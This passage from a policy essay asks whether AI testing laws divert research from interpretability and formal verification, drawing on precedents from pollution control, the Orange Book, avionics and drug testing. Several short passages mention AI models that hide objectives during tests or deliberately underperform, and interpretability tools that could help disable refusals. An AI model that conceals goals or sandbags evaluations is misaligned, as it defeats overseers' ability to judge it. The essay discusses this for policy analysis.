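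They also note that people can escape a bad outcome if they foresee it and can coordinate. For example, the owner of a better technology might sell it below cost until enough people had adopted it. Puffert replies that people usually have poor foresight in the important cases, so one technique can become dominant before anyone knows which is better. David adds in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* that the policy implications are subtler than the critics have presumed.

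For claims about capability, the choice of testing looks sensible even in hindsight, since nobody has a better method. It would become an avoidable mistake if a better method appeared, switching to it were worthwhile, and regulators still insisted on tests. Coordinating a switch should be easier than it was for typists because there are only a few frontier developers, but they cannot agree among themselves to ignore a legal duty. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) found no empirical support for lock-in to inferior choices, but they limit this finding to private markets and add that "in nonmarket contexts less is known". Their scepticism therefore carries less weight where a law sets the standard.

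### What happened to research on sulphur scrubbers

US air-pollution law first required a particular technology and later rewarded results. From 1977, most new coal-fired power plants had to install scrubbers, which generally had to remove 90% of the sulphur dioxide from exhaust gases. The requirement was meant to protect miners' jobs in states with high-sulphur coal by making plants less likely to burn cleaner coal to meet emission limits.

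Congress repealed the 90% requirement in 1990 and introduced tradable permits. From 1995, the dirtiest plants needed a permit for each ton of sulphur dioxide they emitted. They could reduce emissions by any method, and a plant that cut more than it had to could sell its spare permits.

In *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, a working paper for a study published in 2003, Popp (2001) examined whether this change affected invention. He matched US patents on sulphur dioxide control with data on 180 scrubbers, then estimated how much the accumulated patents increased the share of sulphur dioxide that new scrubbers removed. His model allowed for the time an invention takes to spread and become obsolete, and for differences in regulation and the price of low-sulphur coal.

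The number of patents peaked under the older rules and did not rise after 1990, but what the patents achieved changed. Patents from before 1990 lowered the operating costs of scrubbers and had almost no effect on how much pollution they removed. Patents from the 1990s lowered costs and also improved removal, and Popp estimates that each year's patents raised removal efficiency by 1.58%.

The scrubbers that plants installed followed the same pattern. Under the 1977 rule, 44% of new scrubbers removed exactly 90% and only 17% did better. In the 1990s, 73% removed at least 95%. Popp found little evidence that this improvement came from good inventions of the 1970s and 1980s slowly reaching power plants. Even when he assumed that a patent had its greatest effect after 17 years instead of four, the older patents made almost no difference to removal.

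The scrubber data are less conclusive than the patent results. Plants in the 1990s could choose whether to install a scrubber, so those that did may have been the ones with the most to gain from removing more pollution. The reward was also smaller than expected, because permits sold for around $100 a ton, compared with early forecasts of $250 to $350.

Popp's main result suggests that a testing requirement in AI law might leave the total amount of safety research unchanged but direct more of it towards cheaper compliance. For example, developers might automate their tests and reports but do little to find evidence that tests cannot provide. Counting papers or staff would not reveal this change.

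The effect on alternatives to scrubbers is an even closer parallel to the possible effect of AI rules on other assurance routes. Popp cites an estimate that 54.9% of the emissions reductions in 1995 came from switching fuels, for example to low-sulphur coal, the alternative the earlier rule had been meant to discourage. The law was not the only cause, because railway deregulation had made low-sulphur coal cheaper to transport, and the permit scheme began with the dirtiest existing plants, while the scrubber rule had applied to new ones.

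Strict requirements can also prompt research. Hounshell reviewed the control of nitrogen oxides from power plants and reports that innovation in Japan, Germany and the United States came only after strict regulation. An AI law that required evidence about hidden objectives might likewise create demand for methods that few developers would otherwise pay for.

In a permit market for sulphur dioxide, regulators can measure what leaves a chimney, so they can reward a good result without knowing how a plant achieved it. They cannot measure an AI model's safety this way and must judge the evidence instead. A rule that gave credit to any sufficiently good evidence would therefore be much harder to apply than a permit market.

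Popp also suggests, though he did not test this, that companies may prefer not to invent better technology if regulators raise the standard whenever someone does. The Code of Practice could have this effect because it requires state-of-the-art evaluations. A developer that found a better but more expensive method might have to use it on every later model.

### Public and philanthropic funding

The UK's Safeguarded AI programme, which funds work on mathematical guarantees, is a good case for checking whether testing displaced another route, because it changed direction after testing had become the norm. Its budget is £59 million from mid-2024 to the end of 2027, or about £17 million a year. When it dropped its plan for specialised AI in late 2025, it cancelled an £18 million award.

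Dalrymple told ARIA that he would probably have rejected all the applicants. He attributed the change to the pace of AI progress and did not mention testing laws. Ammann moved the £18 million to tools for modelling and proof, so it stayed within the mathematical route. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026) lists proof-based cybersecurity awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team that builds and verifies software.

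The change still removed much of the programme's connection to frontier-model assurance, partly because demand was weak. The programme had planned to demonstrate a way of deploying AI with much less risk than a general-purpose chatbot. According to a programme update on the page Ammann now heads, this plan assumed that developers might not make high-risk models openly available, which the rapid advance of AI proved false. Developers could therefore release powerful models without the guarantees, and governments became less likely to require the guarantees because the prospect of an international agreement was fading.

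This fits the part of the model about missing credit. Ammann writes that a proof is worth only as much as "the set of parties willing to act on it", and gives the example of a regulator accepting a company's safety case. But the programme does not show that testing took staff or money from it. The UK also has no law requiring tests of frontier models, so the case provides no direct evidence about the effect of such a law.

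The UK AI Security Institute funds research on other approaches through the Alignment Project, an international fund. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the fund had grown from just over £15 million at its launch in July 2025 to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also support it. Companies subject to the EU's testing duties are therefore helping to pay for other approaches, though their contributions may be small compared with their own research budgets.

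More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions, so many researchers evidently wanted to do this work. Only 101 applications reached the final stage, and 60 projects received grants. The total number of applications therefore overstates how much good research went unfunded.

Not all of the £27 million should count as spending on other assurance routes, because much alignment research aims to make models behave well rather than to prove to an outsider that they do. Some projects may help with both. LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in language that people can inspect. Researchers at Stanford are trying to make training outcomes more predictable, which could eventually give a developer evidence about a model before testing it.

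The announcement promised a second round for the summer of 2026. But by August, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* stated that a similar programme was unlikely that year, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants. For a researcher considering a career in one of these fields, occasional funding rounds are less dependable than a permanent legal demand for tests.

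Philanthropic funding can be much smaller. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses hardware that could help outsiders check how developers use AI chips. It reports grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for one approach, and says donors had announced a further $2 million to $10 million for this kind of hardware in 2025. Most of the problems it lists had received little or no work by early 2025. The paper attributes this to the unusual situations in which the problems arise, where chip designers, cloud companies and users might all cooperate to deceive the verifier. Few commercial customers need protection against that, so research depends on governments or donors whether or not a testing law exists.

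### Research before and after the laws

Companies were already neglecting some alternatives before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, 2024) reviewed safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It found none on "safety by design", an approach that tries to make systems safe through how they are built.

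Companies also favored testing before then. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. About 20% of corporate papers (255 of 1,272) concerned safety and reliability, compared with about 14% of academic papers (438 of 3,140). The corporate safety papers were concentrated in two categories, "alignment" and "testing and evaluation", and research in both was accelerating. Companies may have been preparing for laws they expected, but a company that sells a chatbot also needs to know whether the product works and whether users can make it produce something embarrassing.

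The wider field changed in the same direction. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), interpretability and other research on understanding models fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. Work on robustness, defences, capability control and threat modelling rose from a combined 18% to 60%. Agent foundations, the most theoretical category, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%.

*Whose Safety?* attributes the change to the rise of large language models. As companies released chatbots, researchers did more work on attacking and protecting them. Most of the period also came before the EU's duties applied, so these figures are not evidence that testing rules drove out other research.

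Interpretability research can also grow while its share of safety papers shrinks. If the number of safety papers had grown by only 21% a year, the rate *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives for staff, the number of interpretability papers would still have risen by about half between 2020 and 2025. That analysis lists interpretability among the three largest categories of technical safety work by number of staff. The shares for some years are unstable because they are based on fewer than 50 papers.

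Seth and Sankarapu see a "verification retreat" at the largest frontier laboratories other than Anthropic that matches a change of emphasis among governments. They do not claim that one caused the other, and they attribute each institutional change to a separate cause. Their main corporate example, Google DeepMind's move to more practical interpretability, followed disappointing technical results.

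Both companies have the same evaluation duties under the EU's Code of Practice, but only Anthropic has continued ambitious interpretability research. This is evidence against a strong effect of the law. The duties could still have some effect, since Anthropic may value this research enough to continue even if they make it harder.

### Separating the law from other causes

Technical difficulty, commercial pressure and legal rules can all lead a company to fund tests before other methods. In the model, technical difficulty lowers the chance that research succeeds. Commercial pressure affects the private benefit, because customers and executives may want results before the next release. The law affects the possible credit and the demand for staff.

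These causes also affect one another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods up to mid-2026, identifies evaluation methods and safety benchmarks as the field's most pressing open problems. Researchers also disagree about how to define a successful result. These problems make a project less likely to produce something useful and less likely to earn regulatory credit, since an official cannot easily accept evidence whose quality specialists cannot measure.

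Testing and interpretability compete for staff, but testing can also help interpretability. Someone has to build models with known faults and check whether a new tool finds them, as AISI did in its experiment with deliberately underperforming models. People trained to design evaluations could do this well, so a law that produced more of them might eventually help interpretability, if some of them had time for work beyond compliance.

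To isolate the effect of the law, researchers would need to compare developers it covers with similar ones it does not. Suppose the share of safety staff working on interpretability fell by ten percentage points at covered companies after August 2025, and by eight points at the others. Other causes would probably explain eight points of the fall at covered companies, and the law might explain the other two. Even this comparison would be weak evidence, because the few providers with duties under the EU's rules differ from smaller companies in many other ways, and some may have changed their plans before the duties began.

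The publication counts cannot support such a comparison. Delaney's count ends in July 2024, and *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* covers papers only up to March 2025. *Whose Safety?* covers only five months in which the EU's duties applied, and many papers from those months would have reported research that began earlier. The counts also leave out work that companies keep private. The most useful data would be each developer's staff and computing budget for each route before and after the duties began, along with the hours it spends on compliance.

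*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market with six AI developers, 51 customer groups, a regulator, funders, the media and an organisation that publishes benchmark scores. In each of 40 rounds, the developers divide their budgets among research, safety and product work, and adjust their research to suit what they think benchmarks and customers reward.

Dave and colleagues studied what happens when an evaluator keeps benchmark questions secret. In the main runs, where language models made the developers' decisions, secrecy narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on 10 of 13 benchmarks and widened it on three. Secrecy also changed how much weight each score gave to different abilities. The gap widened where more of the weight fell on abilities developers had already built up because other benchmarks rewarded them.

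The simulation illustrates how a measurement can influence research, but it is weak evidence about testing laws. Dave and colleagues assumed that developers respond to benchmarks and gave them no other way to show that their models are safe. The simulation also leaves out the internal tests that companies use to decide whether to release models. Dave and colleagues mention rules such as SB 53 only among ideas for future studies, and they state that their simulation "predicts no real market". To make it relevant here, they would have to add a second kind of safety evidence and vary how much credit the regulator gives it.

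They also point out that outsiders cannot observe how real developers divide their research budgets. The EU's AI Office could learn some of this. The Code sets requirements for test teams, so the office could reasonably ask signatories how many people they assigned to compliance testing and what those people worked on before.

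## What happened in computer security, aviation and drug testing

The duties to test frontier models are too new for anyone to know how they will affect other methods in the long run. But regulators in computer security, aviation and medicine have expected particular kinds of evidence for decades. In computer security, the US government ranked mathematical proof above testing, but few companies supplied proofs. Aviation authorities began with a standard centred on testing and later let proof replace some of the tests. Congress removed a reference to animal tests from US drug law in 2022, but most developers still run them.

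### The Orange Book's top class

In the 1960s, computers began to serve several users at once, and the US military needed to keep secret files from users without clearance. Testing did not seem to be enough. In *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997) describe a 1972 panel's report that every team that tried to break the controls of existing systems had succeeded. An earlier task force had concluded that operating systems were too complex to test exhaustively.

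The Department of Defense published its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book, in August 1983. A company submitted its product to a centre within the National Security Agency (NSA) and had to produce the evidence that it met a given class. The centre's evaluators had the final say on whether the evidence was good enough and which class the product met. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) lists the evaluations completed from 1984 to 1998.

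| Class | Main addition at this class | Evaluations completed |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users control access to their own files | 1 |
| C2 | Audit records and tighter access controls | 32 |
| B1 | The system enforces security labels, whatever its users want | 28 |
| B2 | A formal model of the security policy | 6 |
| B3 | A convincing argument that the design matches the model | 5 |
| A1 | Formal verification that the design matches the model | 4 |

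Only 4 of the 76 evaluations, about 5%, were at the top class. There were fewer distinct products than evaluations, because companies had to submit new versions of a product for evaluation too.

NCSC's *Orange Book Appendices* (1985) call the top division "Verified Protection", but even A1 required a company to verify only the design, and nobody had to prove that the program matched it. Robert Boyer and J Moore, who built software for checking proofs, called this a "travesty of mathematical proof". Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI defended the requirement, arguing that proofs about code were irrelevant if the specification was wrong, and that a vendor would be three or four versions further on by the time an evaluation ended.

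The labour needed for verification also favoured the weaker requirement. In one early project, a trained specialist verified two to six lines of code per working day. At that rate, a kernel (the core of an operating system) with 50,000 lines would take one specialist between 33 and 100 years. Fewer than 200 people had the necessary skills.

### Why demand settled lower down

The Orange Book's designers expected companies to start at C2, add the labels needed for B1, and then build the more secure systems the military wanted. Digital Equipment, then a major computer maker, aimed for A1 with a new operating system kernel. It began the project in 1981, had a prototype running by 1984 and started full trials with outside users in late 1989. By then the kernel's intended hardware was slow and expensive compared with the company's newest machines, and much of the market had moved from shared computers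 to individual workstations. Digital cancelled the kernel in 1990, although its engineers were confident it could earn an A1 rating.

Lipner was the manager who made that decision, so his account of weak demand is also a defence of it. Some of his colleagues thought there were enough potential buyers. But Honeywell independently reached a similar conclusion. It sold fewer than 30 copies of the original version of SCOMP, the first system to earn an A1 rating. When it planned a new version, its marketing staff estimated that A1 would add at most 5% to the market available at B3. Honeywell stopped its formal verification work and aimed for B3.

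MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle. Verification and evaluation took years, which made secure products expensive and out of date. Government buyers asked for high security in their tenders, then waived or weakened the requirement and bought something newer and cheaper. Low sales raised the cost of each copy, and export controls shrank the market further.

Official support for proof also did some harm. The evaluation centre endorsed three sets of verification software, and the developers then had to convert them to run on the ageing type of computer the centre used. The software also became subject to export controls. Stephen Walker, who had led the Defense Department's computer security programme, complained that this used up the developers' energy without advancing the technology. An AI regulator that named approved interpretability software could make the same mistake, even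 if it meant to encourage alternatives to testing.

The government eventually created demand for systems with a lower rating, C2. A 1987 policy required agencies handling national security information to use C2 systems, and officials promoted it under the slogan "C2 by '92". Companies had completed 12 C2 evaluations by 1990 and another 20 by 1998. Most vendors submitted their standard operating systems, so government customers could hardly avoid buying one with a C2 rating. A purchasing rule worked when suppliers could meet it with modest changes to products they already sold.

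The top classes had no comparable buyers. But the Orange Book is an imperfect test of whether people will pay for proof, because A1 required both strong evidence and features that few customers wanted. Commercial customers did not use the security labels, and a US Navy experiment found that an email system built on the underlying security model was almost unusable. A company with a simple product could not earn credit for proving it correct unless it also added these features.

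Lipner credits the regime with making companies take security more seriously, but concludes that it diverted researchers into "blind alleys", including formal models of a policy that customers rejected. The requirement for proof steered research towards the regulator's idea of security, much as the scrubber rule described earlier steered invention towards cheaper compliance.

### Proof without the unwanted features

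Governments replaced the Orange Book and its European counterparts with the Common Criteria at the end of the 1990s. This system largely separates what a product does from how thoroughly its maker has shown that it works, so a simple device can earn a high rating. It has seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. ISO/IEC (2022) calls EAL1 "functionally tested" and EAL6 "semi-formally verified design and tested". EAL7 adds a formally verified design.

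Common Criteria's *Certified Products List* gives the following figures for certificates that were still valid, with the latest issued in 2025.

| Level | Valid certificates | Share of all 1,786 |
|---|---|---|
| EAL7 | 5 | 0.3% |
| EAL6 | 171 | 9.6% |
| EAL5 | 353 | 19.8% |
| EAL4 | 373 | 20.9% |
| EAL1 to EAL3 | 377 | 21.1% |
| No numbered level | 507 | 28.4% |

Almost no products are certified at the top level, EAL7, but there is now a substantial market for products at EAL6. The products at both levels are still unusual. Common Criteria's *Certified Products* (2024) lists two products at an enhanced form of EAL7, both data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction. The EAL6 products it lists are mainly chips and software platforms for smart cards.

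Smart cards probably do well because a chip has a limited function, attackers can take one home to study, and replacing millions of cards after a failure is expensive. The design also changes slowly, so a certificate can remain useful for most of the five years it is valid. These are inferences from the kinds of products on the list, not reasons the manufacturers have given.

Official recognition also affects what companies pay for. Under the worldwide arrangement, governments treat a certificate at EAL3 or above as equivalent to EAL2, unless the product meets a profile that an international technical community has agreed. A company that pays for EAL6 may therefore get no more recognition abroad than one that pays for EAL2. European governments have a separate agreement that recognises higher levels for smart cards, and all but one of the 171 EAL6 certificates come from France, Germany and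 the Netherlands.

The United States once put proof at the top of its scale, but it has since abandoned the levels. None of its 181 valid certificates has a level. Each is based on a protection profile, a document that specifies the security features for a type of product and usually how to test them. *CC Statistics 2024*, a report by the Spanish testing laboratory jtsec, shows the same approach spreading. In 2024, 148 of 382 newly certified products relied on a profile alone, compared with 49 certified at EAL6 and one at EAL7.

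This return to tests followed disappointing results. In the late 1990s, researchers who looked for security flaws found that evaluated products resisted attack no better than others. In 2014 the US body responsible for certification decided that broad evaluation of operating systems was not worth its cost, and limited it to narrowly specified tests. Most of the evaluated products had gone through reviews of documents and designs instead of full proofs, so the episode is little evidence for or against proofs. But it shows that regulators can abandon an expensive form of evidence after decades if they can see that it fails.

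Frontier AI differs from these cases in two ways. An AI law can require evidence from every large developer, whereas A1 depended on customers choosing the safer product. Frontier models also change much faster than smart cards and have no precise specification. The Blacker system, which protected a military network, earned its A1 rating after five years of evaluation, and a frontier model would be obsolete long before such an evaluation ended.

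### How proof replaced some aircraft software tests

Aviation is the clearest case of a regime that relied on testing and later accepted an alternative. DO-178B, published in 1992, is an industry standard for aircraft software. Manufacturers could use another approach, but following the standard was the recognised way to satisfy the American and European authorities. The standard emphasised testing, as Moy, Ledinot and colleagues describe in *Testing or Formal Verification*.

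DO-178B listed formal methods among the "alternative methods" that an applicant could propose. The applicant had to persuade the authorities that the method met the standard's objectives, but there were no agreed criteria for showing this. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011) quotes a complaint that the process for getting a formal proof through certification was "not well documented". Formal methods were permitted for almost two decades before they became a routine option.

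### What Airbus substituted

Airbus began transferring formal verification software from researchers to its development teams in 2001, according to *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*. One of the first such programs was Caveat, which analyses code written in C. Airbus used it to replace unit tests, which check small pieces of a program separately, in one critical application on the A380 airliner. Military Embedded Systems dates this change to 2002, while Correnson (2017), in *From 80% to 99%*, gives 2005.

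As a simplified example, suppose a routine must keep a command to a control surface between −25 and 25 degrees. It returns 25 if the input *x* is above 25, −25 if *x* is below −25, and *x* itself otherwise. A tester might run it with inputs of −100, 0 and 100 and check each result. If *x* is a 32-bit number, these tests cover only three of about 4.3 billion possible values.

For a unit proof, an engineer writes the requirement as a formula. If *y* is the result, the formula is

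−25 ≤ *y* ≤ 25

The software then works backwards through the code to find what must be true of *x* for the formula to hold. It considers each path separately:

- If *x* > 25, the result is 25, which is within the limits.
- If *x* < −25, the result is −25, which is also within the limits.
- In the remaining case, *x* is already between −25 and 25, so returning it is safe.

The formula therefore holds for every input. If the programmer had typed 52 instead of 25 in the first comparison, the routine would return values above 25 for inputs between 25 and 52. The three tests would still pass, but the proof would fail and reveal the problem.

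The proof shows only that the code satisfies the formula. A routine that always returned zero would satisfy this formula and make the aircraft impossible to steer, so the engineer also needs to require that *y* equals *x* whenever *x* is within the limits. Someone also has to check that the compiled program, which the aircraft runs, behaves like the code in the proof.

Airbus changed only a small part of its process. Duprat, Favre-Felix and Souyris (2006), in *Formal Verification Workbench for Airbus Avionics Software*, report that unit proof affected only the design phase and the checking of units. The requirements already existed, and the proof addressed the same question as the tests it replaced, so regulators did not have to accept a new theory of what makes an aircraft safe.

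### What regulators wanted first

Persuading the authorities still took considerable work. According to the 2011 presentation on the planned supplement, Airbus got certification credit for its proofs, but this was apparently "not a trivial matter". Wiels (2013), in *Formal Methods in Aerospace*, describes certification as a negotiation throughout development, in which the company and the authorities start from existing standards and can agree special terms for each aircraft. A large manufacturer that was already negotiating with regulators for years could add a new method to the discussion, which would have been much harder for a small supplier.

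An industry committee began revising DO-178B in 2005 and planned to finish in 2008, according to Rockwell Collins' *Formal Methods and DO 178C* (2012). The revised standard, DO-178C, appeared in late 2011. The committee put new techniques into separate supplements, including DO-333 on formal methods, to avoid rewriting the core text. Brown, Delseny and colleagues, who wrote a paper on the draft guidance, worked for an engine company, Airbus, NASA and a French aerospace laboratory. American and European regulators also took part in the drafting group.

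DO-333 supplied the criteria that Airbus had lacked. An applicant must use notation with a precise mathematical meaning, justify the assumptions behind each analysis, and show that the method is sound, meaning that it never reports that a property holds when it might not.

The demands are greater when a proof replaces tests of the compiled program. Those tests also help engineers notice missing requirements and code that serves no purpose, so an applicant who drops them must find these faults in another way. The applicant must show that:

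1. the proof covers each requirement fully
2. the set of requirements is complete
3. data does not flow through the program in unintended ways
4. the program contains no unexplained code
5. properties proved about the source code also hold for the compiled program

Some tests remain compulsory because a proof about software cannot show that the software works properly with the aircraft's hardware. DO-333 therefore lets applicants replace tests only within limits. It identifies what a test contributes, and the applicant must supply each contribution by other means or keep the test.

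Moy and colleagues report that replacing tests with proof was cost-effective for Airbus and Dassault Aviation, partly because it made later software changes easier to check. They have an interest in the result, since they include employees of both manufacturers and of AdaCore, which sells verification software. But the manufacturers kept using proof when they could have gone back to unit tests, which supports the claim.

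The change from DO-178B to DO-178C took 19 years, and general guidance came six to nine years after Airbus first used proof. Formal methods improved greatly over that period, so the standard did not cause all of the delay. It probably slowed wider use, because every applicant had to make the case for formal methods again.

This substitution was possible because aircraft engineers decide what each routine should do before they write it, so they can prove that the code meets that requirement. Nobody writes such requirements for the parts of a frontier model's neural network. Aviation authorities also have long experience of how aircraft fail, from accident investigations and fault records. The Airbus precedent applies much better to the conventional software that isolates and monitors a model than to the model itself.

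### How animal studies became the expected evidence for drugs

Drugs are closer to frontier models in that nobody can fully specify the human body and prove that a new molecule will not harm it. Drug regulators rely mainly on experiments.

In 1937 an American company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous liquid, and more than 100 people died. The law did not require the company to test the product for toxicity. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug. Animal experiments were the most practical way to get that evidence without risking people's lives.

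Congress strengthened the law in 1962, after the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. The amended act provided for companies to submit reports of "preclinical tests (including tests on animals)" before testing a drug on people. The reports had to be adequate to justify the proposed trial.

Regulations and guidance supplied the detail. International guidelines generally recommend toxicity studies in two species of mammal, including one that is not a rodent. The FDA's regulation on applications for human trials refers to studies in laboratory animals or *in vitro* (outside a living body), so it already allowed other methods. In practice, a company that followed the guidelines knew what reviewers expected, while one that left out animal studies had to explain why.

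Animal studies can miss serious dangers. In 2006, six volunteers in London became critically ill after receiving the antibody TGN1412 at about one five-hundredth of the dose that had appeared safe in monkeys. The antibody acted on human immune cells in a way the animal studies had not shown. Critics could cite such cases, but they still needed a method that predicted human reactions better, and evidence that it did.

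### What changed in 2022 and what did not

The FDA Modernization Act 2.0, which became law in December 2022 as part of a spending law, replaced the reference to preclinical tests on animals with "nonclinical tests". The new term still covers animal tests, but it also covers cell tests, computer models and organ chips, which are small devices containing living human cells that imitate part of an organ.

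The statute now permits several kinds of evidence, but does not require the FDA to accept any particular alternative. The company must still provide evidence that justifies a trial in people, and the FDA can ask for animal studies whenever it finds the other evidence inadequate. The act permits other methods, but reviewers still decide whether to rely on them, so news reports that it had "ended" animal testing were mistaken.

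A cautious company may keep running animal studies even if reviewers would probably accept something else. Suppose an animal study costs $2 million, and if reviewers request one later, the delay costs the company $20 million. Leaving out the study saves money on average only if the chance of such a request is below 10%. If the company thinks the chance is 20%, it will run the study. Reviewers then keep seeing applications with animal data and get little experience judging applications without it.

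The FDA tried to address this uncertainty in April 2025 with a roadmap that proposes to make animal studies the exception in safety testing within three to five years. It starts with monoclonal antibodies, a class of drugs that includes TGN1412. Animals are often poor substitutes for people in studies of these drugs because many antibodies act on specifically human targets. In December 2025 the agency issued draft guidance that would let developers of some antibodies shorten or omit six-month studies in monkeys.

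Uptake of new methods has been gradual and limited to specific uses. In September 2024 the FDA admitted a liver chip to a pilot programme for qualifying new methods. If the agency qualifies a method for a stated use, later applicants can rely on it for that use without defending it from the beginning. Admission to the pilot only starts this process. A liver chip also tests for only one type of harm, so a company that uses it may still need animal studies to look for effects on the heart, the nervous system or a developing fetus.

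The statute named animal tests for 60 years, but its wording was only one reason they persisted. The wording has since changed, yet reviewers' experience, the cost of delay and the lack of validated replacements still favour animal studies. California's legislators made a similar change when they replaced "testing procedures" with "assessments" in SB 53. The drug case suggests that this neutral wording will have little effect until someone offers a credible alternative and developers know how officials will judge it.

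Drug regulators have advantages that AI regulators lack. A molecule stays the same after approval, while developers retrain AI models and give them new tools. Researchers can also check a liver chip against drugs known to have damaged people's livers, including some that looked safe in animals. Nobody has a similar collection of AI models known to have caused catastrophes. If animal studies miss a danger, small, closely supervised human trials can still reveal it before the drug goes on sale. A limited release of an AI model offers some of this protection, but it cannot safely reveal whether the model would help someone start an epidemic.

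### When an alternative gained acceptance

The new method did best when it replaced work the applicant would otherwise have had to do. Airbus could drop unit tests, while a company seeking A1 had to do verification on top of everything the lower classes required. Under the EU's Code of Practice, an AI developer with a new form of evidence would be more like the A1 applicant, since it would still have to run its evaluations.

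The old and new methods also had to support the same narrow claim. Unit tests and unit proofs both address whether a routine meets its requirements, so regulators could list what would be lost by dropping the tests. They could not do this for a proposal to replace "testing" in general. A comparable step for frontier AI might be replacing evaluations as the evidence that a monitor detects a known type of deception, or that the software around a model blocks unauthorised network access.

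Someone had to pay for the first use of a new method. Airbus expected lasting savings and was already in regular contact with its regulators, while Digital did not expect sales to cover the cost of finishing its kernel. Large AI developers can afford to try a new method and could propose one in the EU's compliance dialogues. Those dialogues are private, whereas the aviation committee turned early experience into published criteria that any company could use.

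More than one regulator then had to accept the new evidence. The Common Criteria has clear rules for strong evidence, but its worldwide arrangement does not recognize most of that evidence above a low level. An AI developer that sells the same model everywhere would gain little if one regulator accepted a new method and others still demanded the old tests. The aviation committee avoided this problem by including American and European regulators.

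The evidence also had to last long enough to be worth producing, as it could for a smart-card chip or an aircraft program that engineers update under strict controls. Evidence about a frontier model would lose much of its value with the next version, unless researchers could update it with little work. The software that contains a model may change more slowly, which would make it a better place to start.

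Finally, regulators needed a way to find out whether the new method worked. DO-333 requires a mathematical justification for a formal method, and drug researchers can compare a new test's results with known outcomes in humans. For AI, the nearest equivalent to drugs with known side effects is a set of models trained to have hidden faults, like those in the UK AI Security Institute's experiment. Finding these artificial faults is weaker evidence that a method works than finding real ones, because real faults may look different.

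## Proposals for accepting more than one kind of evidence

Researchers and campaigners have suggested several ways for AI lawmakers to let other evidence replace some tests, as aviation regulators eventually did. The proposals differ in which legal text they would change, who would judge the evidence, how developers could game the rules and how much each proposal would cost.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

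The simplest reform would only reword existing duties. Seth and Sankarapu want laws to state what tests, documents and red-teaming can establish, and to set different standards for bounded claims and for claims that a hidden property is absent. Under their proposal, tests are enough to show that a model has some ability or that its bias stays within stated limits, but not that it has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during testing leaves the same record as a model without one.

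In the EU, this distinction could go into Measure 7.3 of the Code of Practice, which covers the documents that support a Model Report. Developers would label each conclusion as bounded or as a claim of absence, and the AI Office would not accept test results alone as support for a claim of absence. California could add the same rule to its requirements for what a framework must contain.

Seth and Sankarapu's categories leave it unclear where the most important claim in current law would fit. They consider tests suitable for narrow limits on capability, but they list "bounded catastrophic capability" among the claims that tests cannot support. A statement that a model cannot help novices make a pathogen could fall into either category, and a developer would argue for the one that is easier to satisfy. A developer could also replace "the model has no hidden objective" with "the model pursued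 no hidden objective in 1,000 test scenarios". The new wording is more honest, and it does harm only if the regulator treats it as ruling out hidden objectives.

Meeting the stricter standard would take far more resources than writing it, and for some claims nobody can meet it yet. Seth and Sankarapu hope that by 2028 a developer's submission under the EU AI Act could include a certificate from an outside verifier that had spent 72 hours in a secure enclave reproducing the developer's evidence about the model's internals. Seth and Sankarapu would start with organisations that already test frontier models, such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute, but they acknowledge that this would concentrate the judging in a few American and British bodies. They also warn that tools for finding the mechanism behind a model's refusal could help an attacker disable it.

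### Making developers justify their tests

Barnett and Thiergart proposed in November 2024 that any regulation based on evaluations require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind those evaluations. Outside experts would review the justifications. Developers could withhold details that would alert attackers to new methods. Regulators could stop development, and some deployments, if tests revealed an unacceptable danger or the justifications were inadequate.

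For an existing model, a developer would have to defend its list of harms, its proxy tasks and its elicitation. Forecasts about the next model rest on seven assumptions. One is that the first warning signs appear far enough ahead of the dangerous ability for testers to notice them. Another is that the developer tracks everything that could make the model more capable, including better data, better algorithms and more computing power.

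If reviewers are 95% confident in each of the seven assumptions, and the assumptions are independent, the chance that all seven hold is 0.95^7, or about 70%. To be 95% confident that all seven hold, the reviewers would need to be about 99.3% confident in each.

Barnett and Thiergart want high-risk development to stop unless the assumptions hold with very high probability. But they find that nobody can currently justify several of these assumptions, especially for models that act on their own. A regulator who applied the rule strictly would halt frontier development, and one who wanted to avoid a halt would be under pressure to accept weak justifications. Lawmakers could require the disclosure without the automatic halt, which would be less forceful but easier to apply honestly.

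Disclosure might also encourage other ways of showing that a model is safe. A developer that cannot show from behaviour alone that its model is performing as well as it can in tests might look for evidence in the model's internals. Tests would remain compulsory, but developers would have a reason to fund research that made the results more credible. Developers could game the rule mainly by reusing the same vague justification for every model. The main cost would be reviewers who understand both AI and the threat in question, and Barnett and Thiergart do not estimate that cost.

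### Asking for a justified claim

Lawmakers could also replace the requirement that developers evaluate their models with a requirement that they show, with adequate evidence of any kind, that the risk from a stated use is acceptable. Most developers would respond with a safety case. Measure 7.2 of the EU's Code already calls for this kind of justification, but in addition to evaluations. Under the reform, developers would run evaluations only where their safety cases needed them, which would still be often for today's models.

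Whoever judged the cases would have to understand every kind of evidence a developer might submit. The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case took its six reviewers roughly 78 working days in total and covered only one risk. If 15 developers each submitted three cases a year, reviews of that size would take about 3,500 working days a year, the full-time work of 16 people. The EU's AI Office has 40 people working on AI safety.

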